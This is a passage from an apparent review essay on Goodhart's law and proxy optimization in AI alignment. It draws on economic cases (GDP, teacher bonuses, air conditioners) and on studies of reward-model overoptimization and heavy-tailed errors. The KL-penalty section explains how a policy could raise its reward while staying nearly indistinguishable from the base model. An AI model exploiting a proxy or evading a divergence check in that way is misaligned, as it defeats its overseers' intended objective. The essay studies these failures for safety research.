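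Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, optimizing the proxy to the end leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department could perhaps gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

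In the happiness example, both conditions hold when both features start at 3, since no attainable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. When both start at 2, Minimal Balance still holds, because the best state has both features at about 3.32, but Actual Balance fails. The conditions therefore distinguish the two cases correctly, which Compactness couldn't do. They also assume less about value, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best.

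Actual Balance nearly assumes the harm, so the argument depends mostly on the theorem. Few people would expect an improvement if an optimizer drove the omitted features to their minimum, but Marks disputes whether it would do so.

### The long run

Neth stresses that the theorem describes the limit of optimization but not how quickly optimization approaches it, and that nobody can derive a rate without substantive assumptions about the optimizer's path. He notes that we may all be dead before the proxy fails, but says it would be foolish to rely on that.

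Optimizing a proxy most of the way can give a much better result than maximizing it. Suppose an optimizer in Neth's world starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 and gives up beauty only when the budget requires it. When happiness reaches 90% of its maximum, total true value is 6.37, up from 6 at the start. At 94% it is back to 6, and raising happiness from there to its maximum lowers it by another 1.75. A system that stopped at 90% would have done good, and the theorem would not apply to it, because the theorem concerns only the maximum.

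The model also has no variable for capability. The attainable states stay the same, and the system only moves further along its route through them. The model is therefore a poor guide to how the error margin changes as systems improve, because Marks's account depends on stronger systems reaching states that weaker ones can't.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the starting state, any improvement in the proxy is also a true improvement if the proxy counts the most sensitive features and weighs them as the true objective does. A feature's sensitivity is the true value of a little more of it divided by the resources needed to produce that increase. The proof assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only to use the freed resources on counted ones.

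Neth's world shows how the guarantee can stop holding. Suppose happiness starts at 2 and beauty at 4, which uses the whole budget. Happiness is then four times as sensitive as beauty, so a proxy that counts only happiness works well. The total rises from 6 to 6.64, where both features are at 3.32 and equally sensitive. If the optimizer continues, the total is back to 6 by the time happiness reaches 4, and then falls to 4.25. People could keep improving the world by changing the proxy whenever the sensitivities change, provided the system doesn't move too far between changes. A system that alters the world faster would need its proxy changed more often.

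Without the efficiency assumption, there is no safe period. A system could then destroy a vast amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only way to rule out a loss in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. But if people can hold every omitted feature constant and keep updating the proxy to count the most and least sensitive features, the process converges on the best attainable state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much it contributes to the true objective, and people who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

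### Does scarcity guarantee a tradeoff?

Marks's view is consistent with the theorem when there are resources to spare, because nothing then stops valued features from increasing together. The two conflict once the spare resources are gone. AI Impacts quotes an example from Grace in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, because everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably in conflict.

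Scarcity produces the tradeoff only if the system can also shift effort from one feature to the other. Suppose a system has one unit of effort and a single lever, which raises a counted feature by 1 and an omitted feature by 0.8. Effort is scarce, but the system can't shift it between the features. Now add a second lever that raises the counted feature by 1.1 and leaves the omitted one unchanged. The system puts all its effort into the second lever, which raises the proxy by an extra 0.1 but reduces the combined gain from 1.8 to 1.1.

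This should worry a defender of correlated values more than the levers that destroy something. The new lever is harmless in itself and only slightly more productive, but under scarcity a slight advantage is enough to draw all the effort. Marks's argument holds only if even these modest shortcuts are hard to find. However, the omitted feature merely fails to improve. It would be driven to its minimum only if there were some way to turn what already exists into resources for the proxy. There will often be a way for features that need upkeep, such as music lessons, which take teachers' time, and less often for features that need none.

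Some valued features also help to produce the counted ones, and here the theorem's assumption about costs is false. Suppose beauty makes people more productive, so that each unit of it adds 4 to the budget in Neth's world:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 + 4y

An optimizer that counts only happiness now keeps 2.53 units of beauty, because up to that level beauty adds more to the budget than it uses. Happiness reaches 4.61, and the total rises from 6 (3 units of each) to 7.13. This is still short of the best attainable total, about 8.4. But the optimizer stops when the joint gains run out and doesn't remove the beauty that produced them, since that would reduce happiness.

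Suppose a more capable system can supply the productivity by other means, so the budget rises to 30 regardless of beauty. The optimizer then drops beauty to zero and raises happiness to 4.86. The proxy rises by a quarter of a unit, but the total falls from 7.13 to 4.86, below where it began. Similarly, a ministry that maximizes test scores has a reason to protect pupils' curiosity as long as curious pupils learn faster, but loses that reason once drilling alone can produce the same scores.

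Once the easy joint gains are used up, scarcity leads to a trade-off between the proxy and an omitted feature only if the feature uses resources that could serve the proxy, and the system can cut the feature without losing more on the proxy than it gains from the freed resources. A more capable system is usually better able to make such cuts because it can find separate controls and substitutes, though it may also find new ways in which one valued thing supports another.

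One of Marks's readers objected that the model assumes its conclusion. As a criticism of the theorem, this is largely right. Assuming that every feature uses resources, and that a system can reach any combination of features its resources allow, amounts to assuming that it can always raise the proxy by reducing a feature the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising. But the assumptions do hold for some features in some situations, and there the conclusion follows however strongly the features were correlated beforehand. Reweighting the features the proxy already counts won't prevent it.

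Neth's appendix extends this to a proxy that shares no features with the true objective. Suppose people care only about x but use y as a proxy because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for resources, optimizing y drives x, the omitted feature, to its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimization. While some resources are unused, x and y can rise together, so they are positively correlated, but once all resources are in use, one can rise only if the other falls.

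### Close by whose measure?

All of these models describe the world in terms of features that people value. A learned system has its own internal representation, in which states that people consider similar may be far apart. More importantly for safety, states that people consider very different may be close together. For example, hospital camera images of a sleeping patient and a patient who has just died are nearly identical, while images of two sleeping patients in different rooms look quite different. A proxy built on these images could have a very small error by its own measure and still confuse a dead patient with a sleeping one.

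Someone who thinks value is fragile would not be reassured to hear that a machine's values are only "slightly wrong". Value might be robust to small changes in human concepts and still be fragile to changes that are small by whatever measure the machine uses. Penalties on side effects have the same problem, because a penalty on change in the machine's representation could ignore a loss that people would find enormous.

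An obvious reply is that machine learning is good at learning measures of similarity. Hand-written rules for recognizing objects broke easily, and models trained on large amounts of data largely replaced them. A system might also learn from data what people consider similar. The dispute is then whether success with objects carries over to values. People agree less about values than about what a tree is. Picking out trees can also help a model predict images, but a system could predict much of the physical world without ever grouping states by how much they matter to anyone.

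Jenner and Treutlein's bound avoids the problem in principle by measuring the error in units of the true objective. But checking the bound requires knowing the true value of every state the system might reach, including states no one has seen or thought to describe.

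## Do the things people value rise and fall together?

Governments, companies and schools have long optimized proxies with roughly human capability. Their experience is the closest thing to a direct test of Marks's premise that valued features are hard to separate.

### GDP and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is a common proxy for how well its people live. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) compare GDP with a broader measure of welfare that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine a person who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing how rich, hard-working or long-lived they will be. The country's welfare is the fraction of American consumption that would make living in the United States equally attractive to this person.

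Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, the correlation between GDP per head and welfare (both in logarithms) is 0.98, and in cruder data on 152 countries it is 0.96. Yet the median gap between the two measures among the 13 countries is about 35%. France's GDP per head was 67% of the American level, but its welfare was 92%, because French people lived longer, worked less and consumed more equally. Russia's GDP per head was 37% of the American level, but its welfare was 21%, mainly because Russians died younger. Mexico had a lower GDP per head than Russia but slightly higher welfare.

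The correlation can be 0.98 despite gaps this large because GDP per head varies by a factor of more than 64 in the sample. Some of the agreement is also built in, because people consume most of what their country produces, so any measure of welfare that includes consumption will follow GDP to some extent.

Marks's premise is about separate features, and these are less closely correlated. In Jones and Klenow's figures for the 13 countries, the logarithm of GDP per head has a correlation of about 0.90 with life expectancy, 0.66 with free time and only 0.12 with equality of consumption. Among the five richest countries, the correlations with life expectancy and free time are negative, though the United States accounts for much of that. The welfare measure also leaves out illness, public safety, political freedom and the natural environment. *Air quality in welfare accounting* reports that omitting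 environmental conditions can substantially overstate or understate how well off a country is relative to others.

As these countries grew richer, voters, doctors and trade unions pressed for things other than GDP, and richer countries could also afford better medicine. None of them maximized GDP and ignored everything else, so the data cover ordinary variation, in which many people look after the features that GDP omits.

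A government that cared only about GDP would have other options. Jones and Klenow point out that long working hours and high investment both raise GDP at a cost that GDP doesn't record. Their benchmark assumptions allow a rough calculation for working hours. Suppose every American worked k times as many hours, and that output and consumption grew in proportion while life expectancy stayed the same. Then:

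change in log welfare = log k − 0.41(k² − 1)

The log k term is the benefit of extra consumption. The other term is the burden of extra work, which grows with the square of hours. If people work 10% more, GDP rises by 10% and welfare by about 1%. If they work 25% more, welfare is slightly below where it started. If they work 50% more, GDP rises by 50% but welfare falls by about 10%, which is overoptimization. Yet if only Americans worked 50% more and the other 12 countries stayed the same, the correlation between GDP and welfare across the 13 countries would still round to 0.98.

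### The air-conditioner dispute

Marks suggested markets as a test case with air conditioners in mind, which alignment researchers were already arguing about. If optimizing for profits and good reviews leads to products very different from the ones buyers would want on reflection, the margin for error is narrow even at human capability.

The argument began in 2022, when John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. He had looked up the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with an average of 4.7 out of 5 stars and a single hose running to the window. Such a unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat outdoors through the hose. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air that was blown out. A second hose would avoid this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat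 away.

Wentworth found no reviews that mentioned the leak, even among the one-star ones. He accepted that the unit cools a room on balance, but thought buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem. He concluded more generally that companies fix the defects customers notice, and that waiting longer doesn't make the other defects visible. He argued that a far more capable optimizer with the same kind of target would put all its resources into looking good.

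Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the defect was much smaller than Wentworth implied. The air leaving the hose is a good deal hotter than the air outdoors, so each unit of exhaust removes more heat than the replacement air brings back. He estimated the fraction of cooling lost as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano estimated the overall loss at 25–30% and expected the part that misled buyers to be smaller, perhaps 10%. He argued that buyers can feel how cool the room is and care more about that room than about the rest of the house.

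Both sides looked for expert measurements, but these had problems too. Wirecutter, a product-review site, had found little difference between single-hose and two-hose units, but it had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit. The US Department of Energy's efficiency rating counts the leak, but it gives 80% of its weight to a test in which outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than indoor air, so little heat leaks in. According to Wentworth, manufacturers of single-hose units had lobbied against counting the leak at all.

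Wentworth attached a cardboard second hose to his single-hose air conditioner and tested it in his bedroom. In *Preregistration*, which he posted beforehand, he predicted that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and probably about twice as large. Christiano expected it to be 33–43% larger. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that both predictions were wrong.

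| Fan setting | Outdoor–indoor gap, one hose | Outdoor–indoor gap, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

With the unit switched off, however, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outdoors, perhaps because neighbouring rooms were cool, so most of the gap did not come from the air conditioner. Wentworth then compared indoor temperatures with those in the switched-off test. On the high setting, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which matched his original guess. But he hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the result depends on which correction is used. Subtracting 13.1°F from each gap in the table instead gives an improvement of about 60% on the high setting and 28% on the low one.

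Christiano and Wentworth eventually agreed on a theoretical estimate that a single-hose unit loses about 40% of its efficiency when cooling a room from 85°F to 70°F. They also agreed that the bedroom test couldn't yield a reliable figure.

A loss of 40% doesn't prove that the market failed its customers. Wentworth priced a second hose at $20 at most, on a unit costing $300 to $500. A reader with experience designing consumer products replied that a second hose also affects packaging, setup and the rest of the design, and that companies already sell two-hose units to people who want them. Some reviewers also notice the defect, such as the product-testing site RTINGS, whose *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review* describes the single hose as bad for performance and efficiency but good for compactness. But its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* rates that two-hose unit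 and the single-hose Black+Decker about equally, so the number of hoses may matter less than the rest of the design.

The dispute's implications for the error margin depend on what the outcome is compared with. The market's proxy served buyers well compared with having no air conditioner, because the room got cooler, but they may have missed a large part of the benefit that the best product at a similar price would have given them. A 40% loss, if typical, is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that a system within the margin will approximately optimize the true objective. But Wentworth said he had cherry-picked the example, so it can't show how common such defects are. It also involves only one level of capability, so it can't show how the margin changes as an optimizer improves.

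### Paying for what can be measured

Economists study the same problem when they ask how an employer should pay a worker whose efforts are only partly visible. In the standard account, performance pay encourages work but also exposes the worker to bad luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends this account to jobs with several tasks. It shows that a strong reward for a task the employer can measure may draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure, so a weaker reward can be better for the employer.

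Their result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's effort. A made-up example shows how much this matters. A teacher chooses how much effort to put into exam skills (t) and into pupils' curiosity (c), and a school can measure only exam skills. The teacher has some motivation m to do both without a bonus, and the school pays a bonus b for each unit of t. The teacher chooses t and c to maximize

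bt + m(t + c) − ½(t² + c²) − stc

If the number s is positive, effort on one task makes the other more tiring, and if it is negative, effort on one makes the other less tiring, as when curious pupils are easier to prepare for exams. The table compares s = ½ with s = −½, with motivation set at 3 and 1 respectively so that both teachers start with the same effort.

| Bonus | Effort on exam skills (either teacher) | Effort on curiosity if tasks compete | Effort on curiosity if tasks support each other |
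|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The bonus has the same effect on the measured task in both cases, so the school can't tell from exam results whether it is encouraging curiosity or eliminating it. When the tasks compete, the school might still benefit overall, because each unit of curiosity lost comes with two extra units of exam effort. The bonus does net harm only if a unit of curiosity is worth more than two units of exam effort. This matches Marks's expectation that a proxy will do well when the features are hard to separate, and it shows that how tasks interact can matter more than how many there are.

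In 2002 the economist George Baker described performance measures by two quantities, distortion and risk. Risk is the part of the measure that depends on luck. Distortion is the angle between two lists of numbers, one recording how much each action raises the measure and the other how much it raises true value. The angle is zero if the measure rewards actions in proportion to their real worth. At 90 degrees, the measure gives no useful guidance, and beyond that, improving it does harm. (Karwowski and colleagues use a similar angle between objectives in their work on reinforcement learning.)

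Suppose a teacher can either teach or drill pupils on past papers. A unit of teaching produces one unit of real learning and one mark. A unit of drilling produces no learning and d marks. The two lists are therefore (1, 0) for true value and (1, d) for marks. Effort costs the teacher half the square of the amount spent on each activity, and the school has to cover this cost. If it pays a bonus b per mark, the teacher supplies b units of teaching and bd units of drilling. The net value is

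b − ½b²(1 + d²)

The best bonus is 1/(1 + d²). With it, the school gets a fraction 1/(1 + d²) of the value it could get by rewarding learning directly. This fraction is the square of the cosine of Baker's angle.

| Marks per unit of drilling (d) | Angle | Best bonus | Share of attainable value with the best bonus | Share if the bonus stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
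| 0.5 | 27° | 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 45° | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 63° | 0.2 | 20% | −300% |

As drilling becomes more effective, the measure becomes less useful, but it always keeps some value if the school weakens the bonus accordingly. If the school leaves the bonus at its original strength, the wasted effort eventually outweighs the benefit of the learning. A skilled agent can therefore make a harmless proxy harmful even if the proxy stays the same. In this example, pupils still learn as much as before, because drilling wastes effort but does no other harm. If drilling also put pupils off the subject, the angle could pass 90 degrees, and the school would then do best to pay no bonus.

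### Measures that people can game

A measure can still encourage useful effort even when people can game it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a general condition for this, which covers their example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. If the agent can shift some effort from desired actions to undesirable ones in a way that improves the observed features, no rule that rewards better features will produce the desired effort. They also prove that if no such shift is possible, some rule will work, and a weighted sum of the features is enough.

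One of their examples is a review site that ranks restaurants by the quality of their reviews and the number of people who visit. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both measures, so the right weighting of the two can make cooking the better investment, as it did for studying. But if an agency sells a package that raises both measures by more than the same effort spent on cooking would, the restaurant can rank higher by moving effort from cooking to the package, and no weighting will prevent this.

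The condition is encouraging for Marks because it can hold even when each measure is easy to game on its own. It also requires the proxy's designer to know which actions the agent can take and how much each one contributes to every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a good substitute for this knowledge, since people can work out a rule by watching the decisions it produces. They also assume that the agent always finds its best strategy. A less capable agent might miss the agency's package and keep cooking, even under a rule that rewards fakery.

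### Which correlations survive

The two kinds of teacher show why records of ordinary behaviour can't settle the question. Without a bonus, each teacher puts m/(1 + s) units of effort into exam skills and the same amount into curiosity. If teachers within a school differ only in their motivation, the correlation between the two kinds of effort is therefore exactly 1, whether the tasks compete or support each other, so an inspector couldn't use it to tell the two schools apart. Once the schools introduce a bonus for exam skills, both kinds of effort rise in the school where the tasks support each other, while effort on curiosity disappears in the school where they compete.

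In the school where curiosity disappears, the correlation came from the teachers' motivation, which the bonus doesn't change. A similar mistake could do real harm in child welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who discusses a tool that scores families for risk partly on their past use of public services such as food stamps. Use of these services may well be correlated with risk in the records. But a family can lower its score by refusing the help, which doesn't make the family any safer. Eubanks argues that the tool may encourage families to do this.

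Marks's argument depends on the correlation coming from the actions available to the system, so that whatever the system does to raise the proxy also raises the omitted features. His suggestion that agents have few actions and many features to affect is a claim about this kind of correlation. The correlation between GDP and welfare doesn't directly support his suggestion, because we can't tell from the countries' records how a government could change one without changing the other.

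An experiment can provide better evidence than records. The schools could offer the bonus to a random group of teachers and have observers assess curiosity in every classroom, which would quickly distinguish the two cases. But the result would apply only to the methods those teachers knew. If a teacher later discovered a way to double the marks from drilling, the schools would need to run the experiment again.

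## Does correlation hold among extreme outcomes?

A correlation mostly describes ordinary cases, because most cases are ordinary. An optimizer looks for the highest proxy scores, and two proxies with the same correlation to the true objective can give very different results there. To see why, write the proxy as a sum:

proxy = true value + error

Suppose for now that the error is independent of the true value, so the proxy is as likely to overrate a bad option by a given amount as a good one. The outcome of selection then depends on how common extreme errors are.

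### Normal errors

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.75. The proxy, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.8 with the true value.

If we pick the draw with the highest proxy score out of 100 random draws, it averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 2.0 on true value. With 10,000 draws, the averages are about 3.9 and 3.1. True value is about a fifth lower than the proxy score in both cases, but selecting from more draws always increases it on average.

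The correlation weakens at the top. It is only 0.38 among the highest-scoring 1% of options, and 0.29 among the highest 0.01%. All the options in these groups have high scores, so the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to which is best. Yet the average true value is 2.1 in the first group and 3.2 in the second. The proxy therefore picked good options, even though the low correlation among them might suggest that it had failed.

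### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the threshold rises. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. If we scale it to the same standard deviation of 0.75, the correlation between proxy and true value is still 0.8, but strong selection gives a very different result.

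| Share of options kept, by proxy score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.2 | 0.3 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value peaks at about 1.7, when roughly the top 2% of options by proxy score remain. As selection becomes stricter, it falls back towards zero, the average for all options. In the top 0.01%, the average proxy score is about 15 units, of which true value contributes only 0.3.

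The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. An option can score 5 with a true value of 3.2 and an error of 1.8, or with an average true value and an error of 5. The first combination is about 1.5 million times as likely as the second if errors are normal, but the second is nearly four times as likely as the first if errors are heavy-tailed.

A general version of this result appears in the work of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean. The error must also be "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two such errors is enormous, one of them is nearly always responsible for it. Finally, extreme true values must be rarer than extreme errors by more than a linear factor. In symbols, for some power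 p greater than 1,

tᵖ × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions, as the minimum proxy score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that meet it approaches the average for all options.

They also prove that expected true value instead grows without limit as selection gets stronger when three conditions hold. The error is independent of the true value, the true value has no upper bound, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t increases. Normal errors meet the third condition.

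Kwa and colleagues call the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean only that optimization ends up no better than not optimizing. If the error is independent of true value, selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. For any given error, a minimum score excludes only options whose true value is too low, so the average true value of those that pass can't be below the overall average.

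The harm from returning to the average depends on what the average is. For a language model, the average is the base policy's behavior, so returning to it wastes effort but may do little harm. If the options are arrangements of the whole world, the average could be the worthless future in Carlsmith's version of the fragility argument.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify cases by the correlation among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong when it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

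If the true value has an upper limit, exponentially distributed errors produce the weak form, in which average true value rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. Power-law errors, which have heavier tails, produce the strong form, in which true value rises and then drops sharply back to the average. If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable under strong selection.

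El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the true value has an upper limit and the proxy's errors follow a power law. If ρ is the overall correlation, selection can become unsafe once the share of options kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, one can safely keep roughly the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, the proxy still distinguishes among top scorers until the share kept falls to around one in 50 billion.

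The rule does not hold in general. In the heavy-tailed example above, where the correlation is 0.8, it would forbid keeping fewer than 75% of the options, yet average true value rises until only about 2% remain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a case with power laws on both sides in which the correlation turns negative only at about one option in four million, although under the rule the danger would begin near one in 256.

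A falling correlation can accompany a rising true value, so it is often more useful to classify cases by where the true objective ends up, which also works when the error isn't independent. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation among the top scorers vanishes but the true objective still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the expected true objective stays below some level short of that maximum, and strong if optimizing the proxy drives the true objective to its minimum. By these definitions, the normal example is benign and the heavy-tailed one is weak, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang would use "strong" for cases where power-law errors return the true objective to its average.

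### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is a convenient assumption but often a poor one. People worry about proxies largely because they expect them to fail in particular kinds of situations, such as when a persuasive but false argument fools the person grading it.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which making a proxy more accurate makes it far less useful under strong selection. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent of the true value, expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. It stops doing so if the error is removed from every option whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average, even though the proxy is then exact for the best and worst options. Without error, excellent options are much less likely than mediocre ones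 to reach very high scores. To score 10, an excellent option has to be 10 standard deviations better than average, while a mediocre one needs an error of only about five standard deviations. Expected true value therefore approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the options that still have errors, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.

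Selection can also do worse than random choice when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As selection on the proxy becomes stronger, the expected true value falls without limit. Checking the proxy for bias and average accuracy at every level of true value would not reveal this problem.

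Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows how such errors might arise. The algorithm adjusts its suggestions to a user's stated wishes, but the suggestions gradually change what the user asks for. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction, and its only error is to underestimate this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction is about 0.8, as in the worked examples. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction has an actual score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

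Normal errors aren't safe either if their spread varies with true value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the spread is widest at one level of true value, best-of-n selection converges on that level. If the spread is widest for the worst options, selection eventually picks the worst options. In one of the paper's simulations, selection backfired even though the proxy ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

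Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The top score among n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so a difference in spread eventually outweighs any difference in means. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

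n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The table applies this formula to a made-up reward model. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | Draws at which wrong answers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 5 × 10²¹ |
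| 1.25 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

A test of pairwise accuracy would barely distinguish these three models, although the first is safe for any practical amount of selection and the last may fail almost at once. (The formula is only a rough guide, especially when n is small.)

### KL penalties

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the model's outputs in the range where the proxy is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

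If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score substantially while staying close to the base policy by very rarely giving answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that a base-policy answer scores above t is 1/t³. A model that behaves normally 99% of the time, and otherwise gives answers scoring above 1,000, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. A model that gives answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.002 nats. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so its average true value hardly changes, assuming that true value isn't itself heavy-tailed. No model could do this if scores were normally distributed, because the largest possible gain would be about 0.55 standard deviations at 0.15 nats and about 0.07 at 0.002 nats.

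Kwa and colleagues note that such policies exist but that training wouldn't necessarily find them. Rewards with an upper limit also rule them out, although a limit can distort the objective. A stock-trading system whose rewards stop at some maximum has no reason to care about gains or losses beyond it. And light tails restore confidence in the penalty only if the error is also independent of the true value. (Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for correlated proxies that uses a stricter divergence than KL.)

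### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models had heavy tails. The scores of a small model, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked approximately normal on random sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). The scores of a medium-sized model, Starling 7B, also looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by another language model, but were ambiguous on random tokens.

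Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for inputs that Starling would score very highly. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence. This is reassuring, but they examined the scores rather than the errors and searched only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments needed heavy tails, so the researchers added them artificially.

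Gao and colleagues had already found overoptimization in language models, which should be hard to find if light tails were enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because answers that exploit the reward model tend to have features people dislike. They don't rule out that better searches would reveal heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails.

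Later measurements suggest that the error in a reward model's score depends on whether the answer is right. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of sampled answers increased.

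Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the same programming task. With one reward model on that task, accuracy peaked when it chose between two answers and had fallen by about 6 percentage points when it chose among 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second answer to choose from, and the loss at 32 answers ranged from about 8 to 17 points.

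Independent errors can't make selection worse than random, so the errors of those three models must have depended on whether the programs were correct. One of the three is a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores looked light-tailed in the earlier tests. Scores that look light-tailed are therefore weak evidence that selection is safe. This is a problem for methods that use only scores, such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously where it is heavy. Gui and colleagues didn't test that method, but they found that a simple measure of the spread among top scores did no better than chance at predicting where limiting the number of draws would help.

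### How much a high correlation is worth

Marks's opponents are right that a high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe. The two worked examples and the recommendation algorithm all have a correlation of about 0.8, yet strong selection gives excellent results in one, average results in another and terrible results in the third. No correlation below 1 would rule out the bad cases.

But a high correlation still has some value. In simulations with independent heavy-tailed errors, Gui and colleagues found that a higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller. On real reward models, ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the tail at predicting where a limit on draws would help. So in practice, proxies that were better on average also tended to be safer among extreme outcomes. Marks's argument depends on roughly this being true for systems that select only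 moderately.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form is plausibly the default, because the gap between a proxy and what people intend is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

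The measurements don't support their claim about the default, at least for light selection, since most of the 65 combinations showed no failure within 32 draws. Gui and colleagues could often locate the failures that did occur. They used half of the prompts to choose a limit on the number of draws and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points over always taking the best of 32. Choosing the limit requires knowing which answers are correct, which is feasible for programs but not for most of what people value.

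Maier and colleagues have a stronger case about selection beyond the tested range. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of draws approaches 1,000. Gui and colleagues also simulated errors with heavy tails that were only slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution, and true value was still rising after 512 draws. Their theory predicts that true value will eventually fall back to the average, but the results up to 512 draws showed no sign of this.

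These results also assume that the options come from the same distribution, but a more capable system would generate different options. Starling's scores had a different tail on random tokens than on fluent text, and Gui and colleagues found that the risk depended on which reward model was paired with which language model. A developer who measured a safe tail on one model's answers would have to measure it again on the next model's.

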